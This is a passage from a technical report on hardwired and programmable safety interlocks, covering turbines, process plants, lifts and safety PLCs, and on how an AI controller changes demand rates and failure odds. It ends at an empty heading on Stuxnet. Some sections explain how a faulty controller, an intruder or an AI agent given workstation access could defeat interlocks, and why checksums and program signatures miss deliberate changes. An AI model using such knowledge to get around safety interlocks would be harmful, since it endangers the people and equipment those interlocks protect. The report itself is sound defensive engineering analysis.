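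A steam turbine's overspeed trip has to be fast because, when the generator suddenly loses its electrical load, the steam that was driving the load accelerates the rotor instead. A rotor's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so reaching 112 per cent of rated speed takes about 25 per cent more energy than the rotor has at rated speed. If the rotor stores as much energy as the turbine delivers in four seconds at full power, and the governor fails to close the valves, the rotor reaches 112 per cent in about one second.

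Older turbines use a mechanical overspeed bolt, an off-centre weight that a spring holds inside the shaft. The centrifugal force on the bolt grows with the square of the speed. At the trip speed, this force exceeds the spring's, and the bolt jumps outwards and strikes a lever. The lever releases the oil pressure that keeps the steam valve open, and the valve closes. Emerson's *Electronic Turbine Overspeed Protection* gives the typical trip speed as 112 per cent of rated speed.

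Newer turbines measure speed electronically. Under the American Petroleum Institute's standard for machinery protection, as summarised in Istec's *What does the API Standard 670 state about overspeed detection systems?*, three separate channels each measure the speed and compare it with the trip value. A relay switches if at least two of them detect overspeed, and the whole sequence takes no more than 40 milliseconds. With this two-out-of-three voting, a single faulty sensor can neither prevent a needed trip nor cause a false one, but the trip fails if two sensors wrongly read low. Bayless, Yates and Shane's *Discussion Group T05*, an agenda for engineers who work with these systems, gives the standard's default as tripping when power is lost, the same fail-safe rule as in a lift's safety chain.

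The electronics take only a small part of the total time. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that the fifth edition of the standard added requirements for the response time of the overspeed system, and that newer protection devices monitor the whole chain from the sensors to the trip valves. In the example above, if the valve takes 0.3 seconds to close after the 40 milliseconds of detection, and steam flows at full rate until then, the rotor reaches about 116 per cent of rated speed. A lighter rotor that stores energy equal to only one second of full power would reach about 126 per cent, so the same trip system may protect one turbine but not another.

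Testing an overspeed bolt means running the turbine up to its trip speed. Emerson calls this risky, partly because nobody knows whether the bolt will act at 112 per cent until the test is over. GE's *Overspeed test upgrade* replaces a traditional test at 110 per cent with an automated one at part speed during shutdown, which avoids high stress on the rotor. Emerson, GE and ABB all sell the electronic alternative, and ABB's *Overspeed bolt replacement* also uses two-out-of-three voting.

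Replacing the bolt with electronics makes a turbine's trip easier to test, but it also puts a program in the trip path, a drawback that these suppliers do not stress. The bolt is not connected to any computer. Emerson's trip is independent of the turbine's governor, but it uses standard input modules from the company's Ovation control system and exchanges data with that system.

### Shutdown systems and relief valves

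A process plant rarely has one motor to switch off, so its safety instrumented system (SIS) closes or opens particular valves instead.

In the IEC's example, a valve has to close within five seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. Suppose the vessel normally runs at 80 bar and has a relief valve set to open at 110 bar. An AI controller with a faulty model of the process opens the feed valve too far, and the pressure climbs past 80 bar. The control system may raise an alarm, but the same error may also have affected the alarm.

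At 100 bar, the SIS acts on its own measurements. In a typical design, three transmitters vote, as on a turbine, and the logic cuts the current to a small solenoid valve. This releases air from the actuator of a separate shutdown valve in the feed line, and a spring closes that valve. The feed stops even if the control system's feed valve stays wide open, because the two valves are in series.

The five seconds limit how fast a fault the SIS can handle. If the pressure rises by 1 bar per second, it reaches 105 bar before the shutdown valve closes, and the relief valve stays shut. Above 2 bar per second, it reaches 110 bar before the valve closes. Designers therefore have to work out the fastest change the control system could cause, as well as which limit it might exceed. A controller that moves several valves at once could raise the pressure faster than any single fault they considered.

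The relief valve has no sensor, logic or power supply. A spring holds a disc against an opening, and the valve lifts when the pressure pushes on the disc with more force than the spring does. For an opening of 10 square centimetres and a set pressure of 110 bar, the spring must press with about 11,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car. No command can change the spring's force, although a technician can adjust it.

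Relief valves respond only to pressure, so they do not protect against an overfilled tank or a poisonous mixture at normal pressure. They can vent only as fast as their size allows, and a blocked outlet or a closed isolating valve disables them. The contents they release may also be dangerous.

A burst disk does the same job with a thin plate that breaks once and then needs replacing. *The FLARE Facility* (Ji, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a plasma-physics machine at Princeton whose gas lines normally run at 40 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Burst disks break at 100, the lines' maximum allowable pressure.

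The vacuum vessel that the gas lines feed needs much tighter protection, because it works at no more than 80 millitorr, about a ten-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A disk that breaks at 100 pounds per square inch cannot enforce that limit, so an interlock closes a valve in the gas supply and cuts the power to the injection circuit if the pressure in the vessel exceeds it. That interlock works with the vacuum control system, whereas the burst disk needs only the pressure of the gas.

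Shutdown systems also need testing, and stopping a plant for each test is expensive. Carrone notes that the process industry uses a maintenance override, which lets technicians test the system without shutting down the process. While an override blocks automatic shutdown, the plant may have only its relief valves for protection.

### A cooling plant with a learned model in charge

Controlling large cooling plants was an early use of AI on physical equipment. In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that a learned model was directly controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres, after an earlier version had only recommended settings to staff. Every five minutes, the model used sensor readings to choose the settings it predicted would save the most energy within set safety limits. The local control system checked these settings before carrying them out, and operators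 could take back control.

Those checks are software, but the equipment beneath them has its own protection. A simplified plant with one water chiller illustrates this. The chiller's compressor pumps refrigerant around a closed circuit. The refrigerant absorbs heat from the building's water in the evaporator and releases it in the condenser, often to a second water circuit that runs through a cooling tower.

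Suppose water enters the evaporator at 12 °C and leaves at 6.5 °C at full flow. To save pump energy, the model writes a setpoint of 40 per cent flow. The building controller rejects this because its minimum is 50 per cent. If someone has mistakenly entered a minimum of 40 per cent or less, the pumps slow down. With the same cooling, the smaller flow would have to cool by 5.5 ÷ 0.4 = 13.75 °C, which would take it below freezing, and ice could split the evaporator's tubes.

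The chiller's own controller should reduce the compressor's output as the water gets colder. If it does not, a flow switch in the water pipe opens when the flow drops below its setting, and the compressor stops.

The model could also slow the cooling-tower fans too far on a hot day. The condenser then cannot shed enough heat, and the refrigerant's pressure rises. At a set pressure, a cut-out switch opens and stops the compressor. If the pressure keeps rising, for instance because of a fire near the chiller, a relief valve vents the refrigerant.

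| Layer | What it can do | Program in the path? |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Write setpoints for temperature, flow and fan speed | Yes |
| Building controller | Reject setpoints outside its limits | Yes |
| Chiller's controller | Reduce the compressor's output | Yes |
| Flow switch and pressure cut-out | Stop the compressor | Depends on the wiring |
| Refrigerant relief valve | Vent refrigerant | No |

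Whether software can interfere with the fourth layer depends on how its switches are wired. If they interrupt the current to the compressor's contactor directly, neither the model nor the two controllers can override them. In some chillers the switches only send a signal to the chiller's controller, which then stops the compressor, so a fault in that controller could disable both its own protection and that of the switches. The owner of a plant would have to check the wiring diagram before giving a model control of the plant.

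These devices protect only the chiller. Each time one trips correctly, the servers or people in the building get less cooling.

### An interlock without an emergency bypass

The FLARE machine stores energy in banks of capacitors and releases it in short pulses. The banks now hold about 2.8 megajoules and will hold 6.3 when all the planned banks are complete. The machine's interlock has to keep people out of the test area while that energy is present. Ji and colleagues, who built the interlock, describe a design based on trapped keys, which stay locked in place until certain conditions hold.

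Staff cannot release the keys to the test area until they have physically locked out the hazardous energy. Several people can enter at once, each with a separate key. Before anyone can restore the energy, staff must account for everyone and search and secure the area. If someone enters at the wrong time, the system is designed to remove the hazardous energy automatically.

Many access systems keep a spare key behind glass for emergencies. FLARE's designers left it out to prevent deliberate or accidental overrides of the sequence. People inside can escape without a key by pressing a button at each key-controlled door, which lets them out in one or two seconds, well within the 30 seconds that the laboratory's rules allow. The likely drawback is for rescuers outside, who have no spare key behind glass to let them in.

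A program controls the interlock's outputs, so the interlock is not hardwired in this report's sense. Its keys and emergency-stop buttons are physical, and the buttons have duplicate contacts. The designers built the program with EPICS, the same software framework that runs the machine. The program turns all outputs off if it loses communication with remote equipment. The system continuously monitors its backup power unit and fibre-optic links, but not each of its duplicate power supplies, so one can fail unnoticed. The high-voltage relays move to a safe position when they lose power, so if the other supply also fails, the experiment should stop without exposing anyone.

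The capacitors stay charged after the supply is cut. When power fails or someone breaches the interlock, the relays disarm the banks and then connect them to ground. Each bank also has a dump resistor, which drains it when operators abort a pulse. A 0.8-millifarad bank with a 3.6-kilohm dump resistor drains from 20,000 to 50 volts in about 17 seconds.

Every capacitor in the bank also has a 15-megohm bleeder resistor across it, with no switch or logic, in case that circuit fails. The resistor takes about ten hours to bring the voltage down to the same level.

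## How often an interlock fails, and how a faulty controller changes the odds

A hidden fault such as a welded contactor or a seized shutdown valve causes harm only if the machine needs the interlock before someone finds the fault. Engineers call such a need a demand, for example when a lift car overspeeds or a vessel reaches its pressure limit. The accident rate depends on how often the interlock fails unnoticed and how often demands occur, and a faulty controller can change the number of demands without altering the interlock.

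### One interlock between two tests

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that an interlock is dead when a demand arrives. Suppose hidden dangerous faults appear at a constant rate λ, and a technician tests the interlock at intervals of T and repairs any fault at once. At a time t after a test, the chance that the interlock has already failed is about λt. This chance climbs from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is half the final value:

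PFD = λT/2

An interlock that has one hidden failure in about 114 years (a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour) and is tested every year (8,760 hours) has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0044. It would fail on about one demand in 230.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) divide such figures into bands, which Carrone lists below. The middle column applies to functions demanded no more than once a year.

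| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The interlock in the example is in the SIL 2 band. Monthly tests would cut its PFD to 0.00037, which is in the SIL 3 band. This helps to explain why ABB asks for monthly tests of safe torque off in the most demanding applications. But Carrone warns that testing too often makes human error more likely.

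The formula holds only if the test finds every fault. Many tests miss some, including the usual check of a lift's safety gear with an empty car at reduced speed. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the dangerous faults, and those faults stay hidden until the owner replaces the interlock after ten years, the average PFD over that time nearly doubles, to 0.0083.

### From demands to accidents

At low demand rates, the accident rate is roughly the number of demands a year multiplied by the interlock's probability of failure on demand (PFD). When demands are frequent, this product greatly overestimates the rate because it counts several accidents from one hidden fault. In practice, the first accident reveals the fault, and someone repairs it before the machine runs again.

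A better formula starts from the moment the interlock fails. The time left until the next test is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. If demands arrive at random at a rate D, the chance of at least one in a remaining time s is 1 − e^(−Ds). Averaging this over all values of s and multiplying by the failure rate gives:

accident rate = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

The table shows the results of both methods for the same interlock, tested yearly. It counts every unmet demand as an accident, although a relief valve or other device may still prevent harm.

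| Demands a year | Demands × PFD | Accidents a year by the better formula | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00042 | 2,360 years |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0032 | 310 years |
| 12 | 0.053 | 0.0080 | 125 years |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.0087 | 115 years |

With the same interlock, a controller that causes 12 demands a year instead of 0.1 makes accidents about 19 times as frequent. Further demands add little, because at 12 a year about 92 per cent of hidden interlock faults already meet a demand, and so lead to an accident, before the next yearly test. More demands cannot raise the accident rate above the interlock's failure rate, which here is one in 114 years.

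This limit is only partly reassuring for an owner who puts an AI controller in charge. Testing loses much of its value when demands are frequent. Testing monthly instead of yearly cuts the accident rate almost twelvefold at 0.1 demands a year, but only by a factor of 2.5 at 12 demands a year, because a demand then tends to occur before a test detects the fault.

An interlock that counted as SIL 2 under the old controller may also drop to SIL 1 under the new one. Above one demand a year, the right-hand column of the SIL table applies, and a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour is at the edge of its SIL 1 band.

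The formula uses a fixed failure rate, λ. If wear from frequent trips doubled λ, the limit would rise to one accident in 57 years. Staff are also tempted to bypass an interlock that trips often, and bypassing it removes the limit.

### What a second channel adds

If an interlock has two channels, as Siemens' emergency stop does, and they fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time t is (λt)². Over the test interval T this averages λ²T²/3, which in the example is about 0.000026, or about 1/170 of the average for one channel.

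Real channels share causes of failure. The same heat can damage both, dirty oil can jam both valves, or one technician can set both sensors wrongly. Suppose 5 per cent of each channel's dangerous failures come from common causes that disable both at once. The PFD is then:

(0.95λT)²/3 + 0.05λT/2 = 0.000023 + 0.000219 ≈ 0.00024

The second channel reduces the PFD by a factor of about 18 instead of 170 because of common-cause failures, which account for about 90 per cent of the remaining PFD. A third channel of the same kind would reduce the PFD only to about 0.00022. Halving the share of channel failures that have a common cause, to 2.5 per cent, would reduce it to about 0.00013 with two channels.

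The 5 per cent figure is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it. Carrone writes that common causes usually account for most failures of redundant systems, and that channels built from different components are less vulnerable to them.

### When the cause of the demand also disables the interlock

So far we have assumed that the demand on the interlock and the interlock's failure are independent. They are not independent in Section 1's tank, where the controller and the high-level trip share a level sensor, so the fault that overfills the tank also stops the trip from acting. A power disturbance that makes a controller malfunction and damages the safety relay beside it would also link the two.

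Suppose the event behind each demand also disables the interlock with probability 0.01. At 0.1 demands a year, this adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, more than twice the 0.00042 from random failures. The total is about one accident in 700 years instead of one in 2,360. A second channel that the same event would also disable improves this only to about one in 980 years, because it reduces only the accidents from random failures.

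This extra term keeps growing as demands increase. At 12 demands a year, a probability of 0.01 gives 0.12 accidents a year, or about one every eight years. So an AI controller that often trips its interlock needs to be much more cleanly separated from it than one that rarely does. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, advises that where failures of the ordinary controls can raise the demand rate, designers should take account of how and how often those controls fail, and keep them independent and separate from the safety system.

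A deliberate attack is the extreme case. An intruder who can reach both the controller and the interlock can disable the interlock and then cause the demand, so the interlock may be almost certain to fail when needed. Intruders have already broken into the safety controllers of at least one plant. The accident rate from such attacks depends on how often they succeed, which neither λ nor T measures. The same method may also defeat a second identical channel.

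SIL figures leave out deliberate attacks because the calculation covers random hardware failures. Carrone explains that such probabilities are not valid even for unintentional systematic faults, such as design errors. Intruders may also learn from a failed attempt. In the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast, Ed Marszal, who heads the process-safety consultancy Kenexis and has long served on the US committee for this field, says that hazard studies traditionally dealt with random failures of hardware and people. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, therefore added a separate security risk assessment, which identifies weaknesses in the safety system but does not produce a PFD for an attack.

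### How reliable may engineers assume the controller to be?

Under IEC 61511, a risk study that treats a failure of an ordinary control system as the start of a dangerous event may not assume an average rate of dangerous failures below 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is about one failure every 11 years, and most companies round it to 0.1 a year. The first row of the accident table uses this rate.

Marszal considers the figure pessimistic for hardware. It would imply about ten failures a year in a small plant with 100 control loops, more than he thinks plants experience. He still defends it, partly because the looser rules for changing ordinary control programs allow human errors. This reason is stronger for a learned model that its owner retrains every month.

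Anyone who claims a controller failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour has to design and maintain the controller as safety equipment, because SIL 1 begins at that rate. For an AI controller, that would mean applying a safety standard to the learned model itself.

The standard also limits the credit for protective actions that the control system performs. Kenexis gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the control system can turn the flame down to a minimum before the safety system has to shut the furnace down. A risk study may count this as reducing the risk by at most a factor of ten. If the controller's own failure caused the low flow, the study should normally give this response no credit, because it may depend on the part that failed. By the same reasoning, an AI controller's built-in caution should not count as protection against its own mistakes.

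The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour prevents optimistic assumptions, but it is not a measurement, and a bad controller can fail far more often. No published survey appears to give a demand rate for AI controllers in service, and AI control could raise or lower that rate. A model that predicts trouble early could keep a process further from its limits than a conventional controller does, while one that saves energy or time by running close to those limits would probably trip the interlock more often.

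AI controllers might also cause demands in bursts, for instance when a process enters conditions absent from the training data, whereas the formula assumes that demands arrive independently. If 12 demands a year all came on one day, the interlock would either work all day or have failed before the first. The accident rate would then be close to that for one demand a year, which is one accident in 310 years. The same 12 demands spread over the year would give one accident in 125 years. Wear would reduce the advantage of bursts.

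Owners could measure the demand rate by counting trips. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller causes fewer than 0.1 demands a year, they would need about 30 machine-years without a demand. Thirty identical lifts could provide that in a year, if they all ran the same model in similar conditions. If the model were retrained every month, owners would need 360 lifts to collect the same evidence before the next version replaced it, unless engineers could justify carrying results over between versions.

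### Do separately written programs fail separately?

An interlock that is itself a program can share mistakes with other programs, as well as wires and sensors. A common remedy is to have different people write separate programs for the same task and compare the outputs. Some systems use two programs and move to a safe state when the outputs differ. A Swedish railway did this in the 1980s by turning its signals red. This protects against any fault except one that affects both programs on the same input.

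Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures coincide only by chance. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simplified anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students did not discuss the task with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

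The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on software research, gives 127 as the number expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, with a result about 100 standard deviations from the prediction.

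Their counts also imply that an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with 0.4 if failures were independent. Stopping the machine whenever the two disagreed would therefore have cut dangerous failures at least fiftyfold, compared with nearly 2,000-fold under independence. The gap resembles the one between 18 and 170 for the hardware channels, and in both cases a small shared part accounts for most of the gap.

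Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in reasoning. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot 180. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

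They limited their conclusion to this one small program and wrote that voting between versions might still be useful. Supporters of the method objected anyway, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of its originators, and some of his former students. They argued that the result came from using student programmers without a strict development process. They pointed out that in a later UCLA experiment, only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 that testers removed from six programs before acceptance.

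Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, but independence concerns whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can cause. They also said that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, leaving the programs little room to differ, and that the published failure rates from UCLA's earlier experiments were much worse than those from their own experiment.

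The strongest support for Knight and Leveson's side came from a NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which Eckhardt and colleagues tested 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the team included one of their critics, used a development method close to UCLA's, and also found that failures were not independent. Even so, by the figures in the reply, an average group of three programs failed about a thirtieth as often as an average single program.

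Experiments like these can reveal dependent failures, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates critical systems need. A designer who multiplies two small failure probabilities is therefore relying on an untested assumption of independence.

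AI coding tools have revived the question by making extra versions easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced programs that passed the entry tests, and 27 of the 48 never failed in a million runs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs were expected. The main cause was again geometric, as many programs drew a circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different.

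Voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Part of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. When two of the three programs shared the circle mistake, they outvoted the correct one.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems in five programming languages. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved a little over 40 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when the same model wrote all of them. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

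These experiments compared programs that do the same job. A controller and its interlock do different jobs, so a geometry error in one is unlikely to recur in the other. Both can still rely on the same wrong figure for the highest safe pressure, or on a hazard study that misses a case. If the same AI tool drafts both programs from the same documents, it may misread a requirement the same way twice, and comparing the programs would not reveal the mistake.

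## Interlocks that are themselves computers

A growing number of interlocks run a program. Since a 2005 amendment, the European lift standard has allowed programmable electronics in safety functions, under the name PESSRAL. Until then, the lift industry had relied on the electric safety chain for more than 30 years (Molema, 2017, *Why PESSRAL is not PESS*). The latest international revision uses the term "SIL-rated circuits", according to Elevator World's *The Latest News on the (EN-)ISO 8100 Development*. Under either name, a program sits between the sensor and the power cut, so anyone who can modify the program can change when the interlock acts.

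### Why makers replace switches with programs

A switch in a lift shaft can detect only that the car has reached one point. A program can combine the car's position, speed and direction with the state of its doors, and engineers can change the combination with few or no new parts. Elevator World's *Lifts in the New Millennium* adds that programmable devices test themselves, record each event with its time, and are simpler to install. With a remote connection, they also need fewer service visits.

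Some lifts could not work without computerised interlocks. TK Elevator's Twin runs two cars independently in one shaft, and the safe distance between them depends on both cars' positions and speeds. A switch at a fixed height cannot calculate that distance. *PESS, PESSRAL, and PESSRAE*, published by the Dutch certification body Liftinstituut, cites the Twin as a design that only electronics made possible. Outside buildings, ABB sells a SIL 3-certified safety PLC that monitors the speed and position of mine hoists.

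### What ISO 22201-1 requires

The international standard for programmable electronic systems in safety-related applications for lifts (PESSRAL) is ISO 22201-1, *Lifts (elevators), escalators and moving walks* (2017), which ISO has since confirmed. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) and a safe state. Elevator World's *PESSRA in Lifts and Escalators* counts 51 functions and 18 safe states, such as removing power from the machine or limiting the car's speed and range of travel.

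The standard accepts SIL 1 to SIL 3. For a function that the lift rules do not list, the manufacturer has to work out the level from how serious the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it, whether they could avoid it, and how likely the dangerous event is. If the result is SIL 4, Liftinstituut advises designing a different system.

ISO 22201-1 also does not adopt the fail-safe rule as a general principle. The rule works for wires and relays because they fail in a few known ways. A processor can freeze with its output switched on, or calculate a wrong speed and carry on, and nobody can list every such failure in advance. The standard therefore limits how often the whole function may fail dangerously, and specifies techniques for meeting that limit. Designers still use fail-safe circuits as one of those techniques.

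IEC 61508, the general standard on which ISO based these rules, restricts reliance on a single processor. To claim SIL 3 with one processor, a designer has to show that at least 99 per cent of the processor's failures are harmless or detected by its self-tests. With two processors, either of which can stop the lift, 90 per cent is enough.

Molema argues that the lift code adopted only parts of IEC 61508 and so allows unsafe systems to be built. *Lifts in the New Millennium* adds that designers need different calculations for rare and frequent demands.

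Suppose an electronic governor has hidden dangerous failures at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of the SIL 3 band for frequent use. Because overspeed is rare, the governor should be judged by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). With a yearly test that finds every fault, the average PFD is 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00044, also in the SIL 3 band. If nobody fully tests the device during a 20-year life, the average rises to 0.0088, which is only SIL 2. Self-tests shorten the test interval for electronic faults, but they do not check whether the safety gear's jaws still grip the rails.

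*Lifts in the New Millennium* reports that many manufacturers use the same component failure rate for rare and frequent demands, take it from generic data, or lack a complete analysis of how the device can fail. The paper gives no count, so it is unclear how many lifts these errors affect.

ISO 22201-1 covers design. It leaves maintenance responsibilities to national rules and planning, and it excludes malicious interference. A governor can therefore fully meet the standard even if nobody has considered who could rewrite its program.

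### An electronic governor, from sensor to brake

Kübler's *Safety rescaled* describes a system that replaces the mechanical governor. Kübler makes sensors and presents mechanical governors as outdated, but its list of the system's functions shows how much moves into the electronics.

A contactless sensor on the car reads a coded band along the shaft. According to Kübler's *Rethinking elevator and safety functions*, the sensor gives the car's absolute position and speed, with no slip between car and measurement. A safety unit compares the speed with its stored limits. In a lift rated at 2.5 m/s, the unit opens the safety chain at 115 per cent of rated speed, or 2.875 m/s. The contactors drop out and the machine brake closes, as in a conventional lift.

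If the car gains more speed, the safety unit releases an electromechanical safety gear. Its jaws grip the rails as before, but an electrical signal triggers them instead of a pull from the governor rope. If the gear needs current to hold its jaws back, a power cut would clamp the car to the rails and trap the passengers, so the installation needs a reserve power supply. Kübler includes backup batteries.

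At worst, a mechanical governor lets 250 mm of rope pass before it grips, which takes about 0.07 seconds in free fall. An electronic governor improves on this only if it can measure, calculate and release in less time. *Lifts in the New Millennium* uses slowness as its example of a fault that failure rates miss, because a function that always acts too late fails on every demand, even if its hardware is perfect.

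| Function in Kübler's system | Usual device without a program | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| Release the safety gear on overspeed | Governor, rope and lever | 3 |
| Check slowdown before a shortened buffer | Full-length buffer, which needs no check | 3 |
| Open the safety chain before the gear trips | Governor switch | 2 |
| Stop unintended movement at a landing | Separate detector and brake | 2 |
| Bridge the door contacts near a landing | Switches and relays | 2 |
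| Act as final limit switch | Switch beyond the end floor | 1 |

In a conventional lift, separate parts perform most of these functions, so one broken switch leaves the others working. Here one sensor and one band can serve all six. The certified parts have their own internal redundancy, but a wrong band, a design error in the sensor or a wrong setting could disable several protections at once. The SIL of each function does not reflect this risk, because designers calculate each level separately.

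The ordinary controls can also use the sensor. Kübler's *Safe System LES03 SGT02* triggers the safety gear independently of the lift's controller, but can send it position data. Elevator World's *When Software Takes Control*, by a manager at the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, describes a shaft sensor that guides normal stops and also detects dangerous states. If such a sensor reported too low a speed, the controller would speed the car up, and the governor, using the same reading, would detect nothing wrong. Only the sensor's self-checks prevent this fault, which is the same one as with the shared level sensor in the overfilled tank.

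### Shorter buffers in exchange for a program

A faster lift needs a longer buffer and therefore a deeper pit. For a lift rated at 5 m/s, the stroke required to stop at 1 g from 115 per cent of rated speed is 1.69 m. *Evaluation of EN 81-20 Requirements with regard to Car Deceleration during Buffering* (Vöth and Vöth, 2025) describes an exception for lifts rated above 2.5 m/s. If electric safety devices monitor the slowdown at the ends of the shaft, the designer may calculate the stroke from the speed at which the car would actually reach the buffer, but the stroke must still be at least 0.42 m.

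A 0.42 m buffer can stop a car at 1 g from 2.87 m/s. In the 5 m/s lift, it saves almost 1.3 m of stroke and even more pit depth, because the cylinder has to hold the fully pushed-in piston.

The lift's controller normally slows the car as it approaches the end floor. If it does not, the monitor must cut the power while the brake still has room to slow the car. Suppose the machine brake slows the car at 0.4 g and takes 0.1 seconds to act. A car descending at 5 m/s travels 0.5 m during that delay and about 2.1 m more while slowing to 2.87 m/s, so the monitor must act at least 2.6 m above the buffer.

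If the monitor also fails, the car strikes the short buffer at 5 m/s, and even at constant deceleration the stop would be about 3 g. The governor would not help, because the car has never exceeded its rated speed. The final limit switch opens only beyond the end floor, which is too late. With the full-length buffer, the same controller fault would have ended in a stop below 1 g without relying on software.

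The margins are tight even for full-length buffers. Vöth and Vöth simulated a lift rated at 4.06 m/s with a 1.2 m buffer. A fully loaded car met the rules, but a car at the minimum mass exceeded 2.5 g for 0.045 seconds, longer than the 0.04 seconds allowed, and briefly reached almost 16 g. They suggest changing the buffer's characteristics to correct this.

Engineers made this trade before lifts had certified computers. Oleo, a buffer manufacturer, describes an emergency device that cuts the motor's power near the end of travel and is normally independent of the ordinary slowdown. When New York City received a request in 1984 for a general waiver to use short buffers with such devices, it objected that the firm seemed either not to have verified the striking speed or to have measured it in cars much slower than those it meant to equip. The same objection would apply to a program that had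 not been tested at full speed with the controller's own slowdown disabled.

*The Development of an Electronic Safety System applied for Elevators* (Okamoto, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2005) presented an electronic slowdown system developed to save shaft space in low-speed lifts without a machine room.

### How a safety PLC checks itself

A safety PLC typically contains two or three processors. Each reads the inputs, runs the program and compares its results with the others many times a second. If they disagree, the controller switches its outputs off, which stops the machine. This catches a damaged chip or a flipped bit in memory, but not a mistake in the program, because every processor repeats it, as both of Ariane 5's guidance units did.

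Self-tests look for faults that have not yet affected a result. The controller writes patterns to its memory and reads them back. It also confirms that each output can still switch off by switching it off for around a millisecond, too briefly for a contactor to react. A separate timer, called a watchdog, switches the outputs off unless the processor resets the timer on schedule, so a frozen program cannot keep a machine running.

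The controller also calculates a program signature, a number that depends on every part of the program and its settings. Engineers record the number when they accept the machine. If it later differs, the program or its settings have changed. Many controllers also have a key switch with run and program positions, so staff have to go to the cabinet before they can load new logic.

Variable-speed drives have similar checks in their built-in software (firmware). Safe torque off (STO) works best when a machine should stop completely, but DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body, notes that people sometimes have to clear a fault or set up a machine while it moves. The drive then holds the machine to a safely limited speed, and the limit stored in the drive becomes the main protection while the guards are out of use.

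Firmware can also supervise braking. Schneider Electric distinguishes a stop that only waits for a timer from one called SS1-r, which measures the deceleration and removes the torque if the measured value goes outside set limits. The carriage in the earlier example moves at 2 m/s and is meant to stop in half a second. If it doesn't slow at all, a monitor that allows it to exceed the planned speed by 0.2 m/s removes the torque after 0.05 seconds, when the carriage has travelled 0.1 m. With only the half-second timer, it would travel 1 m before the torque was removed. In both cases the carriage then coasts unless a mechanical brake stops it.

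### Safety messages on an ordinary network

Safety devices increasingly exchange messages over the same cables as other equipment. Engineers call such a network a black channel, because the safety system is designed without assuming that the network's switches, routers and software work properly. Molema's *A Balancing Act* applies the term to lifts' internet connections, which run through equipment that nobody has assessed for safety.

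The devices at the two ends of the connection check the messages. Suppose a light barrier guards a robot and repeatedly sends a message that the area is clear. Each message carries an identifier, which shows that it came from the right device, and a sequence number, which lets the robot's safety controller detect messages that are missing, repeated or out of order. If no valid message arrives within a set time, say 100 milliseconds, the controller stops the robot. By then, a robot moving at 2 m/s will have travelled 0.2 m.

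The sender calculates a checksum from each message so that the receiver can detect corruption. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. At 100 messages a second, with one in a hundred garbled, a receiver that simply discarded the bad ones would accept a corrupted one about every 136 years. That rate is in the SIL 2 band, so a receiver designed for SIL 3 has to stop the machine when errors persist.

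All these measures are designed to catch accidental errors, not deliberate changes. Anyone who knows how a checksum is calculated can produce a valid one for an altered message, so a valid checksum rules out only accidental changes. The processors in a safety PLC check that their results agree, but they will also agree when they all run a harmful program that someone has loaded correctly. Loading that program changes the signature, but this reveals the change only if somebody compares the signature with the record.

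The remaining barrier is control over who may write the program. Anyone with the engineering workstation and its password counts as authorised, including a careless engineer, an intruder using stolen credentials, or an AI agent the owner has given access.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuge protection

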